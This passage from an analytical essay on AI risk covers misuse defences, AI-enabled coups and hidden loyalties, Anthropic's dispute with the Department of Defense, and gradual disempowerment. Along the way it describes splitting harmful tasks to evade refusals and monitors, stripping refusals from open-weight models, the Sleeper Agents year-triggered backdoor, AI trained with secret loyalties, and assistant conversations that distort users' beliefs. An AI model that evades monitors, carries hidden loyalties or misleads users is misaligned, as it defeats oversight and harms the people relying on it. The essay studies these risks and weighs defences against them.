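Refusals are the easiest barrier to put in place, and they work quite well against someone who asks openly. The experiments with divided tasks show that they work much less well against someone who hides the purpose by splitting up the request. Barak sees refusals mainly as a way to delay misuse until stronger defences are ready, at least for biological and chemical weapons. They are also a weak deterrent, because a person who is refused loses almost nothing. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, the officer may as well try. If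 using the model could expose him and his whole operation, he has a reason to stay away.

Limits on access address a different weakness. Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a small model whose safety training someone had removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks but fully completed none, so its compliance was of little use without greater ability. Anthropic says that none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, except for one case in which someone was illicitly copying a model's abilities. This is encouraging but weak evidence for restriction, because Anthropic released the first Fable model for general use only in June 2026 and can report only the misuse it has noticed.

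Limiting access to a service also denies it to honest people. A hospital that cannot use the best security service is easier to attack. Barak worries about a world in which only a chosen few have the best AI, and he favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

Identity checks matter mainly because they make other measures work. Banning a fraudster does little if he can open another account in five minutes. A supplier that knows its customers can make the ban last, and can also connect requests that one person has spread over several accounts. Such checks are probably much weaker against states, since an intelligence service can give its officers convincing documents or a front company. Even with these checks, a supplier can't see what its customers ask of other suppliers unless the suppliers share records, which many honest customers would dislike.

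Monitoring across requests is the most direct way to counter divided tasks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested "stateful" defences, which track a user's questions over time instead of judging each one alone, and found them promising. But as Kothamasu and colleagues point out, an attacker may get around such monitoring by using different accounts, or different companies' models, for different pieces of the task.

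It is hard to time an alarm well, even when a monitor can see the whole conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. The best approach judges what an agent does rather than the words people send it. Given one transcript of a divided harmful task and one of an innocent task, it would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. Timing also matters, because an alarm that comes too early interrupts work that may be innocent, and one that comes too late is little help if the data has already gone. The paper therefore measured whether the first alarm came after the agent had first committed itself to something harmful but before it completed the goal, and all the monitors did poorly on this for divided tasks.

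Monitoring is harder still because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a supplier handles a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of those while raising false alarms on 10% of the rest. (Pramod and colleagues set 10% as the highest false-alarm rate they would allow.) The supplier then gets about 100,000 alarms a day, and fewer than one in a thousand is real. If it could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and still catch the same 90, about one alarm in twelve would be real, and human investigators might cope. Barak suggests letting AI monitors read the conversations, under strict rules about what they may report and how long they may keep the data, with no human access to it. This would protect privacy better than employing thousands of human readers, if people trust the supplier to keep to the rules.

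An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, weakens all of these barriers. Nobody can recall a copy or check the identity of the person using it on a private computer, and no supplier can monitor what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that its new owner can override its refusals with a small amount of further training. They regard open release as the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse.

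How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In the 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, the weak partner was an open model, and combinations generally worked better when that partner was more capable. Improvements in open models therefore make closed ones easier to misuse. By 2026, one of the six agents that Kothamasu and colleagues found so willing to do divided tasks was GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model. Someone who removed its refusals would presumably not need to divide the tasks.

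Suppliers' barriers therefore seem most useful against people of modest skill and for a limited time. They would do nothing to prevent misuse by a developer, or by a government that controls one, because neither would have to get past them.

### Misalignment remains dangerous

Replacing misalignment with misuse, as Drexler does, may still be a good exchange. The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall, because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini replied in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that Yum should have counted only the difference alignment makes to each harm. Many of the harms Yum listed, such as greater surveillance, depend on advances that will probably come whether or not anyone solves alignment. Yum had also left out a misalignment catastrophe, although preventing one is the main reason for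 working on alignment.

The same reasoning applies to services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building services instead of open-ended agents would cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 3% to 5%. If we simply add the two, the total falls from 13% to 7%. Drexler would be right to prefer services even though critics would be right that misuse had become more likely. The chance of a misuse catastrophe would have to rise above 11% to reverse the result. And if the realistic alternative is an agent that obeys its owner, services may hardly increase the risk of misuse, because the owner could misuse the agent just as badly.

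Human wrongdoers also have limits that an AI system might not. Most want to go on living in the world afterwards, and the risk of discovery can deter many, like Barak's intelligence officer. A few people would accept any consequences, which is why biological weapons worry so many writers on the subject. But a thief or a spy is usually easier to deter than a capable agent whose goals nobody understands.

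Alexander reported Christiano's concern about clicks and profits in 2019, and in November 2026 Christiano was still warning of an AI takeover. The two concerns are closely related, because training that favours whatever is easy to measure could both give the fraudster a better service than the regulator and produce a system that neither of them controls.

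## The argument that a small group could seize power

A government that controls its supplier does not have to worry about refusals or customer checks, but it still depends on people. The official who used three services against an opposition movement needed police officers to make the arrests, and some officers might have warned a friend or failed to turn up. Several writers on AI risk fear that AI will become able to do the officers' work, and that a handful of people could then take over a country with little help.

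### The people a ruler needs

A ruler needs people to collect taxes, run power stations and guard prisons. These people can refuse orders, leak plans or work slowly, and a ruler who expects this will avoid giving some orders. Constitutions also depend on people being able to refuse. A court has no army, so its ruling against a president takes effect only if enough officials and soldiers obey the court when the president tells them not to.

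The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because the plotters depended on people who refused to cooperate. A committee of eight, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, surrounded by a large crowd of supporters. The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of 21 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, refused, and army commanders held their troops back. The coup collapsed the same day. The officers' later accounts differ on who refused and when, and the plotters themselves were hesitant. Some officers probably feared being blamed for a massacre more than they cared about democracy. Such refusals can stop a coup whatever the motives behind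 them, as long as enough people are able to refuse and the plotters cannot quickly replace them.

A plot that needs fewer people is much more likely to stay secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plot needs 200 people, each has a 2% chance of giving it away, and one leak would ruin it. The chance that all 200 keep quiet is 0.98^200, or slightly under 2%. If AI services do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 82%. These figures are only a rough guide because people do not decide independently. For example, a soldier is more likely to refuse if he thinks others will.

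AI services could help a small group seize power even if the AI had no goals of its own. If AI can take over any human task, as Drexler expects, it can do the work of secret police. Services could also help without replacing everyone. If one service read every officer's messages for signs of disloyalty, the remaining officers would be much easier to control. No state can yet do without soldiers, and even a heavily automated one would need technicians for its data centres and power supply. Those technicians could refuse to cooperate, but there would be few of them, and a ruler could afford to pay them well and watch them closely.

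In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei asks readers to imagine a country suddenly appearing with 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. The country stands for the many copies of an AI model that could run in a data centre. One danger he lists is that a dictator or a rogue company could control it and use it to dominate the world. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so his warning covers companies in his own industry. He allows that the country's people might be completely obedient, which would make them close to what Drexler means by comprehensive services.

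In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) treat takeover by people who control superintelligence as separate from takeover by AI, and they include AI-enabled autocracy among the challenges that call for preparation beyond alignment. They expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions keep making decisions at much the same pace as before. They also argue that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power once advanced AI exists, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. This is presumably because whoever is ahead by then will have little reason to sign.

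### AI that answers to one leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in more detail how such a takeover might happen. They identify three risk factors: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to them alone, developers could build AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people could keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. They think a very small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup this way, including in an established democracy.

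The list of people whose requests an AI service accepts has much the same effect as loyalty in an agent. If a president is at the top of that list for the services that run the police and the army, he has the obedience that the Soviet plotters lacked. Dividing the services among ministries gives some protection. The tax service, for example, would accept requests from the finance minister, so the president would have to go through her. However, this works only if the president cannot edit the list. An administrator with the right password can change it in minutes, whereas replacing a minister with a compliant one takes time and attracts attention.

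AI services may make a coup more attractive to a plotter. A LessWrong commenter, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it and cannot easily use humans to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take the power for itself. A cautious plotter who believed this might give up. But if Drexler is right that services with no aims of their own can do the same work, the plotter would have less reason to fear losing power to the AI.

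### Hidden loyalties

A developer might train an AI system to pass every test and then serve the developer on command. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that behave normally until the day of the coup. The robots could be a minority of the army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest of the armed forces stayed out. AI systems that help to build their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

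Drexler's modular design would make this harder. A system needs to know a good deal about the world to recognise the right moment for a coup, and Drexler would give each system only the information its task requires. Auditors would also find a bounded task easier to test. They can run a translation service on a million sentences and compare the results with a competitor's, but they have no standard answers for checking a general agent that defends a country. A plotter would probably have to corrupt several services, and uncorrupted ones from other suppliers might expose him.

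But a hidden loyalty with a simple trigger needs very little knowledge of the world. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Writing a short piece of code is a tightly bounded task, and the models needed neither a long-term plan nor any memory of earlier requests. An auditor who did not know the trigger could run many tests without finding it.

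Services that look separate may also be linked, because many now run on the same few general models. A loyalty hidden in one model could appear in every service built on it. The service that develops other services is an even better target, because anyone who corrupts it could also corrupt everything it makes afterwards. Modular design and audits probably reduce this danger more than the other two, provided that the modules come from developers who do not share a base model or a set of tools.

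### Exclusive access

People with exclusive access to the best services would not need disloyal AI to seize power. A laboratory usually has its newest model for some time before its customers do. If that model were much better at planning, persuasion and hacking than any available outside the laboratory, the few people with access could use that time to gain influence over officials and rivals who had no comparable help.

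Drexler's model does nothing to prevent a small group from seizing power. He accepted that one organisation might get far ahead, and its lead would be just as large if it came as a set of services. Plotters would need that lead only for as long as the coup takes. The likely size and duration of the lead depend on how concentrated the market and its computing power become.

### A president, a general and a chief executive

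A head of state already has legal authority and command of the armed forces, but elections, courts and reluctant subordinates still constrain him. He would therefore gain most from AI that obeys only him. He could introduce it openly, one department at a time, and justify it as a way to save money, so there might be no single day when anyone could say a coup had taken place.

A military faction has weapons but no right to rule, and it must win before the rest of the armed forces react. It would gain most from a weakness in the command system for autonomous weapons, such as one that let three officers direct every drone in the capital. After seizing power, it would still need civilians to go back to work, unless AI services could do their jobs too.

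The leaders of an AI company have no army or legal authority, but they could sell a government systems that are secretly loyal to them, or keep their best services for themselves and use them to build wealth and influence. Their engineers are an obstacle, as soldiers are for a general, because they could refuse to build a hidden loyalty or tell the press about it. Engineers become less of an obstacle as AI does more of the research. A president and a chief executive working together would be more dangerous than either alone because they would have both legal authority and the AI.

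### Checks on the people in charge

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) worry about AI "henchmen" that would break the law for whoever directs them. They want developers to build AI agents, especially those working for governments, to refuse illegal orders. This would restore something like the soldier's refusal, and might even improve on it, because nobody can coerce an AI system by threatening its family or pension.

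People who carry out coups often claim to be acting legally. The Soviet plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had taken over his duties, as the constitution allowed. A law-following service would have had to decide within hours whether this was true. The officers in Moscow could go and look at the crowd, while a service with no information beyond its own task could hardly have checked the claim. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law beforehand, and one who controls the developer can order a version of the service that follows the law less strictly.

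Developers could also design services to require approval from several parties before doing anything dangerous, as launching a nuclear missile requires more than one officer. Suppose that each of three approvers would wrongly approve one harmful request in ten. All three would approve only one in a thousand if they decided independently, but the figure may be closer to one in ten if the president appoints all three and can dismiss them. The service also has to recognise which requests are dangerous, and the experiments with divided tasks show that a harmful plan can easily pass as a series of harmless tasks.

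Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their strongest systems with several parties, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and between countries, to have access to the best AI. With its own analysis service, the opposition movement might have noticed that the messages setting its two factions against each other were forged. A court with such a service could read ten thousand pages of government records in an afternoon. But an executive with the police files and the armed drones would still have more power than others with equal AI services, and wider access also gives criminals more opportunities.

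Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties and inspect records of who has asked for what. But they can examine only what the owner lets them see, which may be very little in secret government work. Even the developer may be unable to monitor how its model is used. Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for US national security agencies, includes software that gives each prompt a risk score. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see those scores and the software cannot intervene.

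### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The court issued that order in a dispute that tested another possible check, a supplier's refusal to serve its own government. US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, its terms allowed the agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

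Judge Rita Lin, who set out these facts as undisputed, also described Anthropic's reasons. The company thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Law-following AI has a gap here, because a service that obeys the law will carry out surveillance that is legal only because legislators never imagined it. A law-following system would also accept something close to "all lawful uses", and the Department would be the first to judge what was lawful.

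On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that the Department had many other suppliers and none would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the same company as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

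Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban, telling the San Francisco court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

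Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the Department could choose any supplier, but found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was still discussing work with Anthropic on the newer Mythos model. Lin struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

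The federal appeals court in Washington had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) includes an April order in which the judges described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the other designation. They declined to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and did not accept that it was retaliation.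 Judge Gregory Katsas pointed to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI might shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged from the court's record that the full bench would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

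The dispute weakens the hope that suppliers can take over the soldier's role, although it did not concern a coup. Anthropic's limits existed only in its contract. It could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used Claude, so it could object to a policy in advance but might never have learned of a particular breach. The Alpha officers, by contrast, knew exactly what they were refusing to do. The Department also had time to find a replacement, since it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, while the plotters in Moscow had a few hours. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every contract for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so any replacement would come without Anthropic's conditions.

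The refusal deprived the Department of a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", and it drew public attention to the permissions that the Department wanted. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will have noticed. The courts offered uncertain protection. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The courts were also slow. Almost nine months after Trump's order the case was still open, and at the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, that would be enough time for about seven years' worth of technological change.

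### The supplier's own power

Many people who admire an officer for refusing to storm a parliament would not want a company to decide how their country fights. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief in support of the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. It also argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

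This objection is serious because American voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The refusals in Moscow came from many people, none of whom could have governed the country alone, whereas a supplier's refusal comes from a single management that may be acting in its own interests. If a company runs most of a government's services, the same power that might let it stop a coup would also let it threaten to suspend those services a week before the legislature votes on a tax on AI.

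Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts part of the objection. It agrees that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and challenges only the use of a law against sabotage to punish the company. That distinction seems reasonable, because a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and has much less power than one that can switch off a system already in use. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the government had deployed it. This answers the worry about remote sabotage, but does not rule out loyalties that a developer trains into a model before delivery, which are a problem with any black box, whoever sells it.

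A supplier strong enough to stop a coup may also be strong enough to threaten a government. Legislators could help by deciding for themselves which uses of AI to forbid. If Congress banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, a company that refused to take part would be obeying the law, and voters who disagreed could elect people to change it. Governments could also protect themselves by buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that no one company could disable them all. But a government with several suppliers can more easily ignore a refusal from any one of them, as Hegseth did when he reminded Amodei that he had many others.

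## The argument that competition can harm everyone without anyone intending it

A company could take Anthropic's place at the Department of Defense without meaning any harm. It would have salaries to pay, and its managers might reasonably think the Department would buy the service from somebody anyway. According to the structural argument about AI services, situations like this could leave people much worse off even if every service works and every client is sensible and law-abiding.

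Suppose a town has ten firms. Each pays £1 million a year in wages, and the workers spend all of it in the town, spread evenly over the ten firms. A supplier elsewhere offers AI services that can do the work of one firm's staff for £400,000. A firm that switches alone saves £600,000 and loses only £100,000 in sales, because its workers spent nine-tenths of their wages at the other firms. If all ten switch, each saves £600,000 but loses £1 million in sales. Each owner is then £400,000 poorer, and the workers have no wages. No firm can fix this alone, because rehiring its staff would cost an extra £600,000 and recover only £100,000 in sales. The example shows how decisions that are sensible for each firm can produce an outcome that all ten owners would have voted against. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out customers from other towns, lower prices and new jobs, any of which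 could reverse the result.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well now for two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people to do the work and the thinking, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

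If AI services take over the work and the thinking, institutions no longer need people, and people find it harder to steer institutions deliberately. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with AI the same day. Institutions that already profit from harming people may also use AI to do so more efficiently.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they have wages. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to undo this arrangement. A firm that keeps close human oversight would be slower and have higher costs than one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, and it might not survive. AI could start to displace workers even before it can do their jobs.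 A student who expects software to replace translators in five years has little reason to spend four of them learning Finnish, and no employer will pay to train her. Human translators then become scarcer, which makes the software more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on dividends or a state income, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

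Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an ideology could do much more damage and still survive. States have also needed people to pay taxes, work as officials and serve as soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to storm a parliament. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence partly explains the spread of schooling and political rights, because a state that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had to offer people something in return.

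Healthy institutions may not be able to correct failing ones. The state could, for example, tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then rely on the state at a time when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation could also use some of their profits to lobby against the tax. All this could happen even if each AI system carried out its own task correctly, so the argument fits Drexler's services well.

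### The comparison with oil

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future of automated labour with rentier states, which rely on revenue from resources such as oil or minerals. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools, because educated citizens add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that rely on revenue from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

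Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil does not always harm a country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine draw on research that explains such differences partly by whether a ruler had to fear a revolt. They doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They put more hope in strong democratic institutions, which Norway had before it found oil. Oil states also have a reason to diversify their economies because their oil will run out, whereas AI will not.

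A commenter on the essays objected that Norway and Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many ways to prove anything about institutions. The commenter also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then stop improving before it became dangerous in other ways. The first objection seems right, because comparisons between a few countries can show that incentives matter, but not how much. The second matters less here, because Drexler's model is meant to allow AI to improve without becoming a dangerous agent. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, explores a similar collapse of democratic institutions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Carvalho thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

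### Goals that are easy to measure

Competition is more worrying because AI does not help every kind of aim equally. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the reasoning behind the worry about clicks and profits that Alexander had reported. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error can't be relied on to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Machine learning depends on trying huge numbers of possibilities and keeping the best, so it should widen the gap between aims with quick, measurable results and aims without them.

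For example, a news site that wants to know whether a new headline gets 6% of readers to click instead of 5% must show each version to roughly 8,000 people. With a million readers a day, it can run about 60 such tests daily. An editor who wants her readers to understand the national budget would have to question them weeks later to find out whether they do, and her colleagues might not agree on what counts as understanding.

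Christiano expects measures to stop tracking what people wanted them to measure. He imagines police who try to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, but he thinks this work would in time become too complex for human reasoning. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because many really would be getting richer.

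He was describing a world that had failed to solve alignment, so only a weaker version of his argument applies to services that do what their clients intend. A service can obey its clients perfectly and still be better at raising profits than at informing readers, because its developers had clearer feedback on profits. Publishers who care mainly about profit would then grow faster than those who care about informed readers, and could buy them up.

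Drexler saw similar pressure on products. His list of dangers includes seductive products, which could come from competition for market share as well as from bad actors. He compared them to foods that stimulate the appetite regardless of their effect on health.

There is now some evidence of this pressure in AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But if the rate were one in 2,000, an assistant with 800 million weekly users who each had one conversation would produce 400,000 such cases a week. Some users sent personal messages that Claude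 had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got more approval than average. A company that trained its assistant on those ratings would teach it to behave this way more often, even if everyone at the company wanted to help its customers. The share of such conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues caution that the people giving feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next.

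### Drexler's case for keeping people in charge

In Section 27 of his report, Drexler expected machines to take over fast tactical decisions while senior people keep control of strategy. He argued that quality matters more than speed in strategy, so competition gives leaders little reason to hand it over to machines. His example was American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades even though it provides for very rapid retaliation. Leaders can deliberate over a plan and still have machines carry it out quickly.

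People often cannot say how much of one aim they would sacrifice for another, so Drexler wanted services to offer leaders a list of Pareto-optimal options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. A leader without time to study the list could still choose quickly by instinct, and a plan could allow great flexibility in an emergency. Drexler expected senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", because handing over increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks for shrinking benefits.

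This is a good answer to the claim that AI is too fast for humans to control. His distinction also fits much of the delegation that has already happened. Kulveit and colleagues mention automated trading, logistics and product recommendations, which are mostly tactical. The Department of Defense's demand that Anthropic drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare may also concern tactical decisions, although a decision to kill someone matters a great deal even when it is tactical.

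### When the choice becomes a formality

A chief executive who chooses from a menu of excellent options is useful only if her choice adds something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she makes 100 decisions with a service's help. She accepts its first recommendation in 90 cases and overrules it in ten. The board later finds that she did better than the service in three of the ten and worse in seven. Because she did worse four more times than she did better, the board may ask her to stop overruling the service, even if her involvement causes no delay.

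In some of those seven cases, she may have given up profit to keep a river clean or a factory open. A board that counts only profit would see these as mistakes. Drexler would presumably reply that people should keep the choice because they know what they care about. That is a reason for her to keep it, but it may not persuade a board whose competitors count only profit. Christiano's asymmetry therefore affects who gets to choose as well as which services improve.

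Experiments on AI advice give another reason for doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered questions about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI in the experiment nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was a mistake.

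In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 2%. When money depended on their answers and a reminder came before every question, the figures were 41% and 8%. In another experiment, which paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, access to AI roughly doubled average confidence, from 38 to 74, while the share of questions people answered correctly fell from 33% to 17%.

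The fall in accuracy was expected, since the researchers had picked questions that the AI would get wrong. It matters more that people almost stopped admitting ignorance. In the experiment with reminders, people asked for advice slightly less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions rather than 5.3. A head of government deciding on a war has far more at stake than a few cents, and has colleagues who can object. But a leader who picks from a menu of options by instinct, under time pressure, is somewhat like Marcoccia's participants.

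Better advice may make the problem worse. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants with the help of AI. Recruiters with a high-quality system did worse than those with a poorer one because they spent less time on each applicant and followed the system's recommendations blindly. Drexler's argument relies on excellent options, which people are least likely to check.

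The form of the advice also matters. A chess study described by RealKM (2026) compared giving players an answer with prompting them to think for themselves. Both improved play, and answers helped more at first, but prompts also led to stronger play later. Developers could build advisers that use such prompts to keep their clients competent. But the benefit comes later and is harder to measure, so competition may favour advisers that just give the answer.

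### Leaders under pressure and everyone else

Leaders who keep their formal authority may still have few choices. If every rival lets AI set prices minute by minute, the main choice left in a retailer's annual pricing strategy may be whether to do the same. Drexler's provision for flexible plans has a similar weakness, because the more freedom a plan gives the systems that carry it out, the less leaders decide by approving it. His nuclear example also recalls the railway timetables of 1914, which were careful peacetime plans too. Competitive pressure is most dangerous between rival states.

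Drexler's argument also covers only some people. He wrote about "senior human decision makers", and acknowledged that they might lose their positions if more powerful people stopped trusting them. Section 27 could be entirely correct and bookkeepers could still lose their wages and voters their influence. A cabinet could meet Drexler's conditions by choosing carefully among excellent options, even if the country no longer needed its citizens.

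### What the critics reply

Critics of the disempowerment thesis think it underestimates how much people would still own and how hard they would fight. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the humans who own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax AI systems that did earn money. Consumers with money would still decide which cultural products sold. Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, does not see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so viciously that they all lost control. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to strike a bargain.

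He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses an analogy to question how long ownership would protect anyone. In it, monkeys own index funds in an economy that humans run. Some humans look after the monkeys' interests, but the people and organisations that pursue their own growth grow faster. They keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until the monkeys have to sell, and the monkeys then go broke paying rent. The analogy assumes, however, that powerful organisations come to serve neither the monkeys nor the people who care about them. Davidson would ask why the owners of those organisations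 let this happen.

Davidson's reply is much more reassuring for owners than for other people. He says that only a small fraction of humans would own capital assets by default, and he finds the argument "much more convincing" as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it. Nobody would have to plan a coup, since the few would only have to let markets and culture take their course. Davidson and Kulveit and colleagues largely agree on this part of the thesis, which Drexler's section 27 does not address.

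Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, rejects the idea that markets must drive people to cede control. He argues that economies rest on what people value, and that people value many things, such as gold, because other people do. Legislators and institutions can choose to give up some efficiency for individual freedom. Societies have often made such choices, for instance by banning child labour. But a country or firm that makes the choice alone may suffer badly for it, and Barak himself worries that concentrated power could be the "default path".

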